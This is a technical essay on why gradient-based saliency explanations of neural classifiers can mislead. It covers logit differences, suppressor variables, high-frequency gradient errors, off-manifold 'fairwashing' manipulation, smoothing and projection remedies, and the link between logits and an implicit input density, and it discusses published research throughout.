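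In *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026) use weight of evidence to test explanations rather than produce them. They run a randomised explanation method many times on the same input and calculate how strongly the runs support the hypothesis that a given set of features matters. The result measures how consistent the explanations are, or how well they agree with a reference, rather than the evidence about the classes.

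### When both classes are improbable

The log-odds of $i$ against $j$ are conditional on the answer being one of the two, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues build this condition into their definition of pairwise weight of evidence. Suppose a classifier assigns a photograph probabilities of 0.998 for truck, 0.0019 for cat and 0.0001 for dog. Cat is 19 times as probable as dog, so the logit difference is 2.9, the same as for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. A heatmap of cat against dog could look equally convincing in both cases. For the truck photograph, the cat and dog probabilities sum to only 0.002, which shows how little the comparison has to do with the prediction.

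The model's log-odds are also less reliable for such pairs. Let $q$ be the true probabilities at an input. The expected loss exceeds its minimum by $\sum_k q_k \log(q_k/p_k)$, and the part of this that comes from a wrong ratio between $i$ and $j$ is

$$(q_i + q_j)\left[r \log\frac{r}{s} + (1 - r)\log\frac{1 - r}{1 - s}\right]$$

where $r = q_i/(q_i + q_j)$ is the true share of $i$ within the pair and $s$ is the model's. If cat and dog are really equally probable and the model makes the cat 19 times as probable, the bracket is 0.83. For a photograph that must show one or the other, the mistake adds 0.83 to the expected loss. For the truck it adds 0.0017, so training does very little to correct it.

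A network may have learned a good ratio of cat to dog probabilities from photographs of cats and dogs, but the loss hardly constrains that ratio on photographs of trucks. Similarly, at any given point in a text, the loss hardly constrains a language model's probability ratio for most pairs of tokens.

### A feature with the same distribution in both classes

Even when the log-odds are exactly right, their gradient can be nonzero for a feature that has no association with the class. For example, the earlier classes A and B could have a second feature, $x_2$, with mean 0 and variance 1 in both. On its own, $x_2$ can't distinguish the classes better than chance, but within each class it has a correlation of 0.8 with $x_1$.

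For two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the log-odds are linear, and their gradient is the inverse of $\Sigma$ times the difference between the class means:

$$\Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.56 \\ -4.44 \end{pmatrix}$$

With equally common classes, the log-odds are $5.56\,(x_1 - 0.8x_2)$, so feature 2 gets four-fifths of the weight of feature 1. It gets this weight because feature 1 is the class mean plus noise, and $0.8x_2$ is the best available estimate of that noise. Subtracting it reduces the noise variance from 1 to 0.36 and raises the best possible accuracy from 84% to 95%. If $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the probability of A is 0.996. If $x_2$ is also 1, the probability is only 0.75, because much of the reading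 on feature 1 is probably noise.

The gradient gives the effect of changing one feature while the other stays fixed, but in the data the two tend to move together. If $x_2$ increases by 1 and $x_1$ by the 0.8 that usually goes with it, the log-odds change by $5.56 \times 0.8 - 4.44$, which is zero up to rounding.

Statisticians call a feature like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned brain researchers about such variables. These researchers often read a classifier's weights as a map of where the brain responds to a task. In the paper's simplest case, one channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second records only the disturbance. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the two get equally large weights.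 In another example, with unequal variances, the channel that contains no information about the class gets twice the weight of the channel that does. Haufe and colleagues point out that a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut in the wrong place.

Their remedy for linear models is the activation pattern, which multiplies the weights by the covariance of the data. In the example above, multiplying (5.56, −4.44) by $\Sigma$ gives (2, 0), the difference between the class means. (The covariance of both classes pooled together gives a different first number, but the second is still zero.)

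Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores that a range of explanation methods would give for two such classes. For standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the ideal weights are proportional to 1 and $-c\,s_1/s_2$, so the suppressor's weight can be arbitrarily large. Plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline input, all gave the suppressor a nonzero score. (The printed formula for integrated gradients is wrong, since for a linear model each score is the weight times the feature's distance from the baseline, but the conclusion stands.) The activation pattern and a few other methods that account for correlations in the data gave it a score of zero.

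Subtracting logits doesn't solve this problem, because $x_2$ really does change the odds between the two classes.

### What the weight of a suppressor means

One can reply that the weight is correct, since the classifier uses feature 2 and replacing that feature with its average would lower the accuracy from 95% to 84%. Haufe and colleagues agreed that the large weight was necessary to compensate for correlated noise, but they objected to reading it as a sign that the channel contains the signal.

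Weight of evidence is additive, which makes the disagreement precise. If $x_2$ comes first, its weight is 0, and all the evidence comes from $x_1$ given $x_2$. If $x_1$ comes first, its weight is $2x_1$, and the weight of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $3.56x_1 - 4.44x_2$. The total is the same in either order. Feature 2 therefore provides no evidence by itself but a good deal once feature 1 is known.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) already distinguished a feature's influence on a model's decisions from its statistical relation to the class. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods are meant to find the features a model uses, but argue that this isn't enough for the purposes people have in mind. If a hiring model has a nonzero weight on a protected attribute,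 that weight alone doesn't show whether the model is discriminating or removing the attribute's influence from other features.

*Feature salience* (2026) makes a similar point about image watermarks. A watermark that appears equally often in every class can still get a high score because the model subtracts it from the pixels underneath. An observer could easily mistake that score for a sign of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on the watermark to identify the class.

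*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives a medical example. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. The true log-odds of diabetes rise by 0.4 for each unit of glucose and fall by 0.16 for each unit of carbohydrate. A doctor who ignored the breakfast would misread the test, but the negative weight on carbohydrate does not mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. If 15% of patients have diabetes, a reading of 140 makes the disease almost certain in someone who ate no carbohydrate, while in someone who ate 100 units the probability is about 2%.

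Martin and Haufe want breakfast to get no importance. They modify Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over different sets of known features, by treating the known features as if someone had set them by hand. Glucose would then carry no information about diabetes or breakfast, so the spurious link between the two would disappear. The method requires knowing what causes what, and a classifier's gradients don't contain that information.

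A simpler remedy, which Wilming and colleagues propose, is to count a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class. This rule fails when features matter only in combination. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and the class is whether they match. Neither coin alone is associated with the class, but together they determine it. For this kind of reason, Martin and Haufe agree that testing features one at a time is insufficient.

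Other recent remedies keep the original aim. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) extends the activation pattern beyond linear models. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) examines whether removing correlations between features before training improves explanations. In its theoretical analysis of two features, only partial regression removed the suppressor from the ideal classifier, while whitening methods based on eigendecomposition did not.

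It is less clear how often suppressors dominate real explanations. In *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018) added an artificial signal to some of the 38 usable channels recorded from electrodes in the brain of one patient with epilepsy, then trained linear classifiers to detect it. Channels without the signal got misleadingly high weights only when the signal was weak, and even then they rarely ranked among the top ten. This is somewhat reassuring, though it comes from one patient and an artificial signal.

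It is a little surprising that the strength of the signal mattered, because in the example with two normal distributions, moving the class means ten times as far apart multiplies both weights by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged. It probably mattered because Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda's classifiers penalise large weights, so once a strong signal separates the classes, removing noise helps little. Neural networks trained with similar penalties may also use suppressors less than an ideal classifier would. Their heatmaps would then look cleaner because their log-odds are less accurate. For example, a classifier that ignored feature 2 would have the cleaner gradient (2, 0) but be right 84% of the time instead of 95%.

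## Why accurate log-odds can still have misleading gradients

A suppressor variable gets its weight because it changes the odds between two classes. A trained network can also have large gradients that correspond to almost no change in the odds, and subtracting logits doesn't remove those either.

Srinivas and Fleuret show how this can happen by adding a sine wave with a tiny height and a very high frequency to the loss. The same trick works on a logit difference. In the earlier example with one normally distributed feature and equally common classes, the true log-odds of A against B are $2x_1$. Suppose a network has learned them exactly, and someone then adds $0.01\sin(1000x_1)$ to the logit of A but not to the logit of B. The logit difference and its gradient become

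$$f_A - f_B = 2x_1 + 0.01\sin(1000x_1), \qquad \frac{d}{dx_1}(f_A - f_B) = 2 + 10\cos(1000x_1)$$

The log-odds change by at most 0.01 and the probabilities by at most 0.0025. The expected loss rises by less than 0.00001, which is too little to detect with an ordinary test set. But the gradient, which should be 2 everywhere, ranges from −8 to 12 and has the wrong sign for about 44% of inputs.

Subtraction can't help here because the sine is in only one of the logits. It does change the odds, just by very little.

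The gradient still describes the network correctly, but only for tiny changes to the input. The wave goes from trough to peak over 0.003. In an ordinary digital image, with black at 0 and white at 1, neighbouring shades are 0.004 apart, so the slope at one shade is no guide even to the next. The wave hardly matters over a larger step. If $x_1$ increases by 0.1, the log-odds rise by between 0.18 and 0.22, close to the correct 0.2.

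### How sharply the error bends

An error of 0.01 can have a slope of 10 only if its slope changes very quickly. If the slope could change by at most 1 per unit of $x_1$, it would take a distance of at least 10 to fall from 10 to zero, and the error would grow by at least 50 over that distance. In general, if the error stays within $\pm\delta$ and its slope changes at a rate of at most $M$, the slope can't exceed $\sqrt{2\delta M}$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $M = 1$, the limit is 0.14. For the sine, $M$ is 10,000 and the limit is 14.

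Much of the research on this problem comes from image generation. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In classifier guidance, the gradient of a classifier's log-probability for a chosen class, such as "dog", steers each step towards images of that class. A wrong gradient therefore produces wrong images, even if the classifier's predictions are accurate.

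In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) construct a sequence of classifiers by adding high-frequency waves to the true class probabilities. The expected loss of these classifiers approaches the minimum, but the error of their gradients stays away from zero or even grows without limit. The paper also proves that this can't happen if the classifier and the true probabilities both meet certain smoothness conditions. In that case, if the classifier's expected loss exceeds the minimum by $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared error of its gradient is at most about $d\varepsilon$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

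The gradient of a logit difference is the difference between two log-probability gradients, so its error is at most the sum of theirs. But the guarantee is weak. Halving the typical size of the gradient error requires reducing the excess loss by a factor of 16, and Sahu and colleagues construct a case that shows this rate can't be improved. The bound also grows with the number of dimensions, and even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072.

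### Measured errors

Nobody knows the true posterior gradient for photographs, so measuring a classifier's gradient error directly requires artificial data. Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, used points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one per class. They placed a small normal distribution on every point to get a density they could differentiate exactly. They then trained a classifier with cross-entropy and measured the average distance between its log-probability gradient and the true one.

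The distance was 0.190 for one class and 0.181 for the other. When Chao and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalised errors in the gradient, the distance fell to 0.052 for both classes. They also tracked the errors during training in five runs. With cross-entropy alone, the gradient error rose even as the loss fell.

This is good evidence that training can improve a classifier's probabilities while making its gradients worse. The size of the error is harder to interpret. Chao and colleagues averaged it evenly over a region of the plane, including places with few data points, where cross-entropy hardly constrains the classifier. The error is also a distance between two vectors, so it combines differences in direction and length, while a heatmap usually shows only direction. In a third version of the experiment, they multiplied the ordinary classifier's gradients by a constant, as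 people often do in classifier guidance. This would not change a heatmap, but it raised the average error to 2.73 and 2.62, about 14 times what it was before scaling.

For photographs the evidence is indirect. Chao and colleagues generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and scored how much information the images contained about their intended class. The score was 0.38 with an ordinary classifier and 0.58 with one trained to match gradients. Multiplying the ordinary classifier's gradients by a constant raised its score to 0.46, so the gradients' length was probably part of the problem, but rescaling made up only part of the difference. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the scores were 0.15 with the ordinary classifier, 0.24 with its gradients rescaled and 0.28 with the classifier trained to match gradients.

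Overfitting is a likely source of such errors. *Improving Discriminator Guidance in Diffusion Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn to tell real images from generated ones. Such a network's only output is the log-odds that an image is real rather than generated, so its gradient is already the gradient of a logit difference.

If the network's loss is 0.01 on every training example, its output must be at least 4.6 for each real example and at most −4.6 for each generated one. If a real and a generated example lie 0.001 apart, the output must change by at least 9.2 over that distance, an average slope of at least 9,200. Verine and colleagues prove for the one-dimensional case that, when the two distributions overlap, the mean squared error of the gradient grows in proportion to the number of training examples. The error keeps growing as long as the network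 still memorises all the data, because adding examples brings neighbouring ones closer together.

But an overfitted network doesn't have accurate log-odds. An output of 4.6 where the classes overlap is badly wrong, and the error would show up on a test set. Verine and colleagues have a separate theorem for the harder case, in which the output oscillates closely around the correct log-odds and the gradient is arbitrarily bad. The theorem shows only that such a network exists. As printed, it lets the cross-entropy itself be arbitrarily small, which is impossible when the distributions overlap, but the argument works for the excess over the minimum cross-entropy.

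### Directions in which the data don't vary

The errors described so far require sharp bends, but gradients can also be wrong when the function is perfectly straight. Almost all combinations of the 3,072 numbers that make up a photograph look like static, so researchers often assume that real images lie on or near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions. Cross-entropy constrains the network's values on that surface, and therefore its slopes along it, but not its slopes in directions that point away from it.

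*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) illustrates this with a bank that decides on loans. Its model has a weight of 0.9 on the applicant's gender and 0.1 on income, so it discriminates heavily, and the gradient shows this. The bank then adds the applicant's tax as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of income in tax, so $0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$ is zero for every applicant, and the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the model's output without changing any decision. The weights are now 0.9 on gender, 400.1 on income and −1,000 on tax, so gender seems not to matter.

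Explaining a logit difference would not have exposed the bank, because the manipulated gradient is already the gradient of the log-odds. The model is a logistic regression with one output, and Anders and colleagues differentiate that output before the sigmoid.

Their general theorem also covers logit differences, although they don't discuss them. Suppose the data lie on a $d$-dimensional surface in a $D$-dimensional space. For any function with a single output and any target map, there is another function that has the same values on the surface but a gradient close to the target. With the gradients suitably scaled, the mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$, or about 0.01 for a 30-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. The single output can be $f_i - f_j$, so adding the required change to $f_i$ alone produces a classifier with the same predictions on the data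 but a false explanation of $i$ against $j$. Adding a separate term to every logit except one could falsify all $K - 1$ independent differences at once.

The experimental evidence is less conclusive. Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers to keep their outputs while producing heatmaps in the shape of the number 42. The heatmaps matched this target closely, with a structural similarity of around 0.8 on a scale where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. But the heatmaps explained single logits. Retraining may have added some of the false slope equally to every logit, and a logit difference would cancel that part. An attacker who expected a logit difference could train against it instead.

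Language models have the same weakness. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, merged a text model with a second one whose large gradients dominate those of the first without affecting its predictions. Saliency maps then highlighted irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of". A logit difference would remove the second model's effect on the gradients completely only if that model's output raised all the logits equally.

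An attacker can also change the image instead of the network. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues made a hard-to-see change to a photograph of a dog that turned the network's explanation into that of a cat photograph. They repeated this with 100 randomly chosen images for each of six explanation methods. Every image kept its classification, and the network's outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

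They trace the effect to curvature. The inputs for which a network gives the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a small step along it turns the gradient a long way without changing the output. Their bound on how far the gradient can turn holds for any single output of a network with smooth activation functions, so it covers a difference between two logits. They tested the attack only on the logit of the winning class, but the method doesn't depend on that choice, so it would probably work on a logit difference too. A perturbation designed for one target might only partly work on the other.

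If the true log-odds change gradually, two photographs that look the same should have nearly the same true gradient. So at least one of the network's two conflicting explanations must be wrong about the data, even though the network's log-odds barely differ between the photographs.

These are all deliberate attacks, but ordinary networks also have large slopes in directions that lead away from the data. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to estimate the surface on which CIFAR-10 images lie. They then added random noise of a fixed size, either along the surface or at right angles to it. When a network had little or no robustness training, its output changed more with the noise at right angles. The output here is the vector of class probabilities, in which any component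 shared by all the logits cancels, so such a component can't explain the difference.

### Temperature scaling

Many networks are overconfident, and the usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number $T$ chosen on held-out data. Dividing by $T = 2$ halves every log-odds value and the gradient of every logit difference but doesn't change the gradient's direction.

A network can therefore go from badly calibrated to well calibrated without any improvement in its heatmaps. In the sine wave example, dividing by 2 reduces the wave's height to 0.005 and its maximum slope to 5, but it also reduces the correct part of the slope to 1, so the ratio between them is still five.

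Temperature does change the direction of targets that weight the alternatives by probability. In the three-class example, weighted contrast for A had the gradient (1.25, 0.75). With $T = 2$, the ratio of B's probability to C's falls from 3 to 1.7, so C gets more weight. The gradient becomes (0.68, 0.55), and feature 2 now counts for 80% as much as feature 1, up from 60%. Someone who calibrates a network and then explains it with weighted contrast will get a somewhat different heatmap, though not necessarily a better one.

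### Smoothing and projection

SmoothGrad, a common remedy, averages the gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added. For the sine, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 reduces the false slope from 10 to about 0.00004 and leaves the correct slope of 2 unchanged. A standard deviation of 0.001 is too small, and the false slope falls only to about 6.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose a smoothing method that needs one backward pass, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. Their networks use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and has a kink at zero. They replace ReLU with a rounded curve when they compute the explanation, but keep ReLU for predictions. As they made the curve rounder, the explanations of the manipulated photographs returned to what they had been before the attack. Both this method and SmoothGrad also made new attacks harder, even when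 the attacker targeted the smoothed explanation.

Smoothing doesn't help in the loan example, because the bank's manipulated model has the same gradient everywhere, and averaging over nearby inputs returns 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000 again. Anders and colleagues instead project the gradient onto the directions in which the data vary. Income and tax can only move together, in the ratio 1 to 0.4, so projecting either model's gradient gives 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, and gender again has the largest value.

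Those directions are hard to find. For simple images of digits and clothing, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. CIFAR-10 has too few images for that, so they trained an autoencoder, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. Projection also does not correct errors along the surface, so it would not remove the sine if $x_1$ varies in the data.

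### Training for better gradients

Developers can also train the network to have better gradients. One method penalises the squared length of the gradient during training. Others add noise to the training images or use adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images that an algorithm has altered to make it misclassify them.

None of these methods distinguishes between directions along the data surface and directions away from it, yet Srinivas and colleagues found that the methods suppress the slopes pointing away from the surface first. Their explanation is that separating the classes requires slopes along the surface, so reducing those slopes raises the cross-entropy, while reducing the others does not. They also prove that, for very small noise, the share of a network's response that comes from off-surface noise equals the share of its squared gradient that points off the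 surface. Robustness to such noise is therefore equivalent to having gradients that follow the surface.

They compared the gradients with the class-conditional score from a diffusion model, using a measure of how similar two images look to people. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with the strength of the penalty, peaked and then declined. Beyond the peak, the network also became less sensitive along the surface, and its accuracy fell steeply. The pattern was the same for gradient penalties, training with noise and adversarial training, with ten training runs each.

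This is encouraging but only indirect evidence about logit differences. Srinivas and colleagues wanted the gradient of the best possible classifier and used the score $\nabla \log p(x \mid i)$ as a stand-in. The log-odds gradient is the difference between two such scores. A network's gradient could resemble one score because of features that all classes share, which don't help distinguish between them.

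They also claim that the best possible classifier has no gradient on a "distractor", a part of the image whose distribution is the same in every class. The suppressor in the earlier example fits that definition, but the best classifier gives it a weight of −4.44. The claim holds if the distractor is also independent of the rest of the image within each class, as a background might be if dogs and cats appeared in front of it at random.

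### Explaining the data or explaining the network

Smoothing and projection change what the heatmap measures without changing the network. SmoothGrad gives the average slope over a neighbourhood, which is often closer to what people want because they rarely care about changes smaller than one shade of grey. Projection leaves out how the network reacts to inputs unlike the data, which sometimes matters. Unlike the raw gradient, the projected gradient doesn't show that the log-odds of the bank's manipulated model fall by 10, enough to reject almost anyone, if a clerk records an applicant's tax as 0.01 too high.

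Training with a gradient penalty or gradient matching produces a different network. If developers deploy the new network, an explanation of it may be both faithful and closer to the data, but with some loss of accuracy. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments on CIFAR-100, a gradient penalty lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 76.6%. If developers keep using the old network, the new network's gradients describe it only to the extent that both have learned the same thing.

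The ordinary and penalised networks may have learned much of the same thing. Srinivas and Fleuret used each network's gradients to pick out the least important pixels, replaced those pixels with the image's average value and measured the ordinary network's accuracy. The ordinary network stayed more accurate when they used the penalised network's gradients than when they used its own. Replacing pixels is a large change, so the ordinary network's response probably depends on broad features that both networks share, while its gradient also contains slopes that matter only over tiny distances. But all these gradients were of single logits, so some of the penalised network's advantage could come from a smaller gradient component common to all its logits.

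## What information about the input's density is discarded

Srinivas and Fleuret suspect that the gradients of ordinary logits look sensible because the logits contain a model of how probable each input is. If they are right, a logit difference discards useful information about the input's density.

The idea is older than their paper. John Bridle connected softmax classifiers with probability models of their inputs in 1990, and Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, developed the connection for deep networks. They interpret each logit as the log of a joint density, which measures how probable it is to draw both this input and this class, up to a constant:

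$$\hat p(x, i) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{Z}$$

Here $Z$ is a single number that makes the total probability equal 1, and the hat distinguishes the network's implicit density from the true one. Summing over the classes gives the implicit marginal density:

$$\log \hat p(x) = \log \sum_j \exp f_j(x) - \log Z$$

So the log-sum-exp is the implicit log-density of the input, up to a constant. Dividing the joint density by the marginal gives the ordinary softmax, so this interpretation doesn't change any prediction. It does split the gradient of a logit into two parts:

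$$\nabla f_i = \nabla \log p(i \mid x) + \nabla \log \hat p(x)$$

The second part is the same for every class, so a logit difference drops it.

Grathwohl and colleagues describe their method as using "the extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits". Every softmax classifier has an implicit density in this sense, because the log-sum-exp of its logits can always be computed, but whether that density resembles the true one is an empirical question.

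### Two classes on a line

The earlier example had two equally common classes and one normally distributed feature, with variance 1 and a mean of 1 in class A and −1 in class B. If the logits are the true log joint densities, they are $-(x-1)^2/2$ and $-(x+1)^2/2$, apart from a shared constant, and their difference is $2x$.

At $x = 1$, where A's density peaks, the gradient of A's logit is zero because the posterior contributes 0.24 and the marginal density contributes −0.24. At $x = 10$ the gradient is −9, almost all of it from the marginal density. The log-odds of A against B still rise at a rate of 2 there, and the gradient is negative only because increasing $x$ moves the input further from both classes. Someone looking at a saliency map of A's logit might wrongly conclude that a higher value counts against class A. The gradient of a single logit can therefore give a false impression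 of the prediction even when the network's implicit density is exactly right.

The gradient of the log-odds is 2 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 10$, although the true density is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ times lower at $x = 10$. A gradient-based explanation of the logit difference therefore looks the same for a typical input as for an extremely unlikely one.

Now suppose the logits are $x$ and $-x$. Their difference is again $2x$, so the probabilities and the loss are the same as before. But the log-sum-exp is now lowest at zero and rises in both directions, away from the data. As a density, it would make $x = 10$ about 7,100 times as probable as $x = 1$. It isn't even a valid density, because its total over the whole line is infinite and no finite $Z$ can bring that down to 1. (Pixel values have an upper and a lower limit, so $Z$ is finite for images, but the density can be just as wrong.)

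Some of the density information that the logit difference discards depends on how the input is encoded. Recording $e^x$ instead of $x$ divides the density at each input by $e^x$, which subtracts $x$ from the log-density of both classes. This changes the shape of the marginal density but not the log-odds of any input.

### The mean logit

The log-sum-exp isn't entirely separate from the posterior. Rearranging the earlier formula for the log-probability and averaging over all $K$ classes gives

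$$\log \sum_k \exp f_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_j f_j \;-\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \log p_j$$

The first term on the right is the mean logit. The second depends only on the probabilities. For the logits (2, 1, 0), the two terms are 1 and 1.41, and the log-sum-exp is 2.41. Adding 10 to every logit changes the first term to 11 and leaves the second at 1.41.

The mean logit is therefore the only thing in the logits that the probabilities don't already determine, and no logit difference can recover it.

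The second term equals $\log K$ when all classes are equally probable and grows as the network becomes more confident. The logits $x$ and $-x$ have a mean of zero everywhere, so their log-sum-exp measures only confidence, which is highest far from the data. With the true log joint densities as logits, the mean is $-(x^2 + 1)/2$, which falls fast enough to outweigh the growing confidence.

### How training affects the mean logit

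Cross-entropy doesn't act directly on the mean logit. If a training example has logits (2, 1, 0) and the first class is correct, a small gradient step on the logits would change them in proportion to 0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. These changes sum to zero, so the mean stays at 1.

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) argue in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* that training nevertheless raises the log-sum-exp on the training data, because the log-sum-exp is close to the logit of the correct class. This holds in this example, where a step of size $\eta$ raises the log-sum-exp by about $0.15\eta$. But the mean logit doesn't change, so all of the increase comes from greater confidence. If the third class were correct, a step of the same size would lower the log-sum-exp by about $0.42\eta$. Neither change depends on how common such inputs are.

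Real training adjusts weights that all classes and inputs share, so it can change the mean logit as a side effect. Suppose the last layer has the weights (3, 1) for class A and (1, 1) for class B, and the two classes are equally probable for some image of class A. The loss then falls fastest when the hidden vector moves in the direction (1, 0). Moving one unit in that direction raises A's logit by 3 and B's by 1, so the mean logit rises by 2. For an image of class B, the loss falls fastest in the opposite direction, which lowers the mean logit. After training, the mean logit would differ between images, but mostly according to their class.

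Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, does affect the mean logit. With plain gradient descent, the loss doesn't change the average row of the last layer, so only weight decay changes it. At a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, 100,000 steps would shrink the average row to under 1% of its initial length. If the average bias also shrank, the mean logit would be close to zero for every input, and the network's log-sum-exp would contain almost no information beyond what is in the posterior.

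This argument assumes an idealised optimiser. Developers normally lower the learning rate during training, which weakens the decay, and Adam can push the average row away from zero, as it did in the small language models described earlier. Still, the argument gives a reason to doubt that an ordinary image classifier stores much information about density in its mean logit. If the mean logit hardly varies, heatmaps of raw logits should look much like heatmaps of mean contrast.

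### Matching the implicit density to the data

Srinivas and Fleuret trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 to test whether a better implicit density gives better gradients. They trained one as an ordinary classifier and another with added score matching, which brings the gradient of the model's log-density closer to that of the data.

Score matching works without the true gradient. Integration by parts turns the mean squared error between the two gradients into an expression that depends only on the model. Half of that error equals, up to a constant,

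$$\mathbb{E}\left[\operatorname{tr} \nabla^2 \log \hat p(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \nabla \log \hat p(x) \rVert^2\right]$$

where the average is over real data and the first term is the total curvature of the log-density. For example, if the data are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model is normal with mean 0 and variance $v$, the expression is $-1/v + 1/(2v^2)$. It is lowest at $v = 1$, the correct variance.

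Srinivas and Fleuret applied this to the logit of each image's correct class, whose gradient is the implicit class-conditional score. They estimated the curvature by comparing the image's logit with those of noisy copies. They also penalised extreme curvature, because otherwise the model can put an infinitely narrow spike of density on every training image.

A third network was trained with the opposite method, "anti-score-matching", which increased the curvature up to a limit. The fourth was trained with only the gradient penalty described earlier. Score matching reduced accuracy to 72.2% and anti-score-matching reduced it to 74.9%, both larger drops than with the gradient penalty.

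One test added random noise to real images and measured how much the logit of the correct class changed. Under the density interpretation, this change is the log of a density ratio. The ordinary network gave noisy images a higher density than real ones, which is a serious failure because noisy images are far rarer than clean ones. Noise usually lowers the class probability, and if it did so here, the log-sum-exp must have risen by more than the logit. Anti-score-matching raised the density of noisy images relative to real ones further, while score matching and the gradient penalty reduced it.

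Another test started from random inputs and followed the gradient of a logit upwards, which should lead to a peak of the implicit density for that class. Simonyan and colleagues used the same method to find images that maximise a class score. None of the resulting images in this test looked realistic. A separately trained classifier identified the correct class for 59.47% of images from the ordinary network, 16.40% with anti-score-matching, 72.75% with score matching and 80.07% with the gradient penalty.

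These percentages depend heavily on the training settings. When Srinivas and Fleuret varied the strengths of the score-matching and curvature penalties, the result for score matching ranged from 0.97% to 85.64%. The worst of these networks could barely classify, but even among those with at least 71% accuracy, the results ranged from 41% to 86%. Some score-matched networks did worse than the ordinary one, and the best did better than the network with the gradient penalty. The test also doesn't isolate the density, because gradient ascent on a logit increases the sum of the log-posterior and the log-sum-exp, so an image could become recognisable as a dog through the posterior alone.

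The pixel tests described earlier agreed with this ranking. The gradients from score matching and the gradient penalty preserved accuracy best, and those from anti-score-matching did worst. Srinivas and Fleuret measured accuracy rather than the change in a logit because that change is also a density ratio, so it would test the implicit density instead of the classifier.

These results are consistent with the hypothesis that a better implicit density improves the gradients, but density is hard to separate from smoothness. The score-matching expression already includes a gradient penalty, and the gradient penalty alone worked about as well. Perhaps both methods remove the steep, small-scale slopes that make heatmaps noisy, and the better density is a by-product.

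Srinivas and Fleuret also conjecture that ordinary training accidentally aligns the implicit density with the data, which would explain why standard saliency maps look structured. Their noise test counts against this conjecture, at least for random directions. They suggest that stochastic gradient descent may implicitly penalise gradients, but leave the reason for the alignment as an open question.

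### Reconstructing images from shifted logits

*Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence that the mean logit isn't arbitrary. An image generator trained to reconstruct photographs from only the logits of an ImageNet classifier preserved colours, textures and backgrounds as well as the class.

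They then added the same constant to every logit before reconstructing an image, which changed the image but not the classifier's prediction. With an adversarially trained ResNet-152 and shifts of up to 0.3 in either direction, the main effect was on contrast and sharpness, though in one hockey scene three players merged into one. With a standard ResNet-152 and shifts of up to 0.1, the effect was much weaker. Some colours changed, and large negative shifts removed some of the content.

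Teterwak and colleagues brightened or darkened an image, computed its new logits and found the constant that, when added to them, best recovered the original logits. If the fit minimizes squared error, this constant equals the original mean logit minus the new one. For the adversarially trained network, the constant rose with brightness, so brighter images had a lower mean logit. For the standard network, it rose and then fell. The constant also rose with sharpness in both networks, but the changes were much larger in the adversarially trained one.

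They point out that cross-entropy gives a network no reason to relate logit shifts to image features, and attribute the relationship to an inductive bias of the training procedure. This fits Srinivas and Fleuret's idea that ordinary training puts more information into the logits than classification needs. But contrast and brightness aren't density, and these experiments didn't test whether the mean logit acts as a log-density. For that, it would have to combine with the confidence term so that the total was higher for common images than for rare ones.

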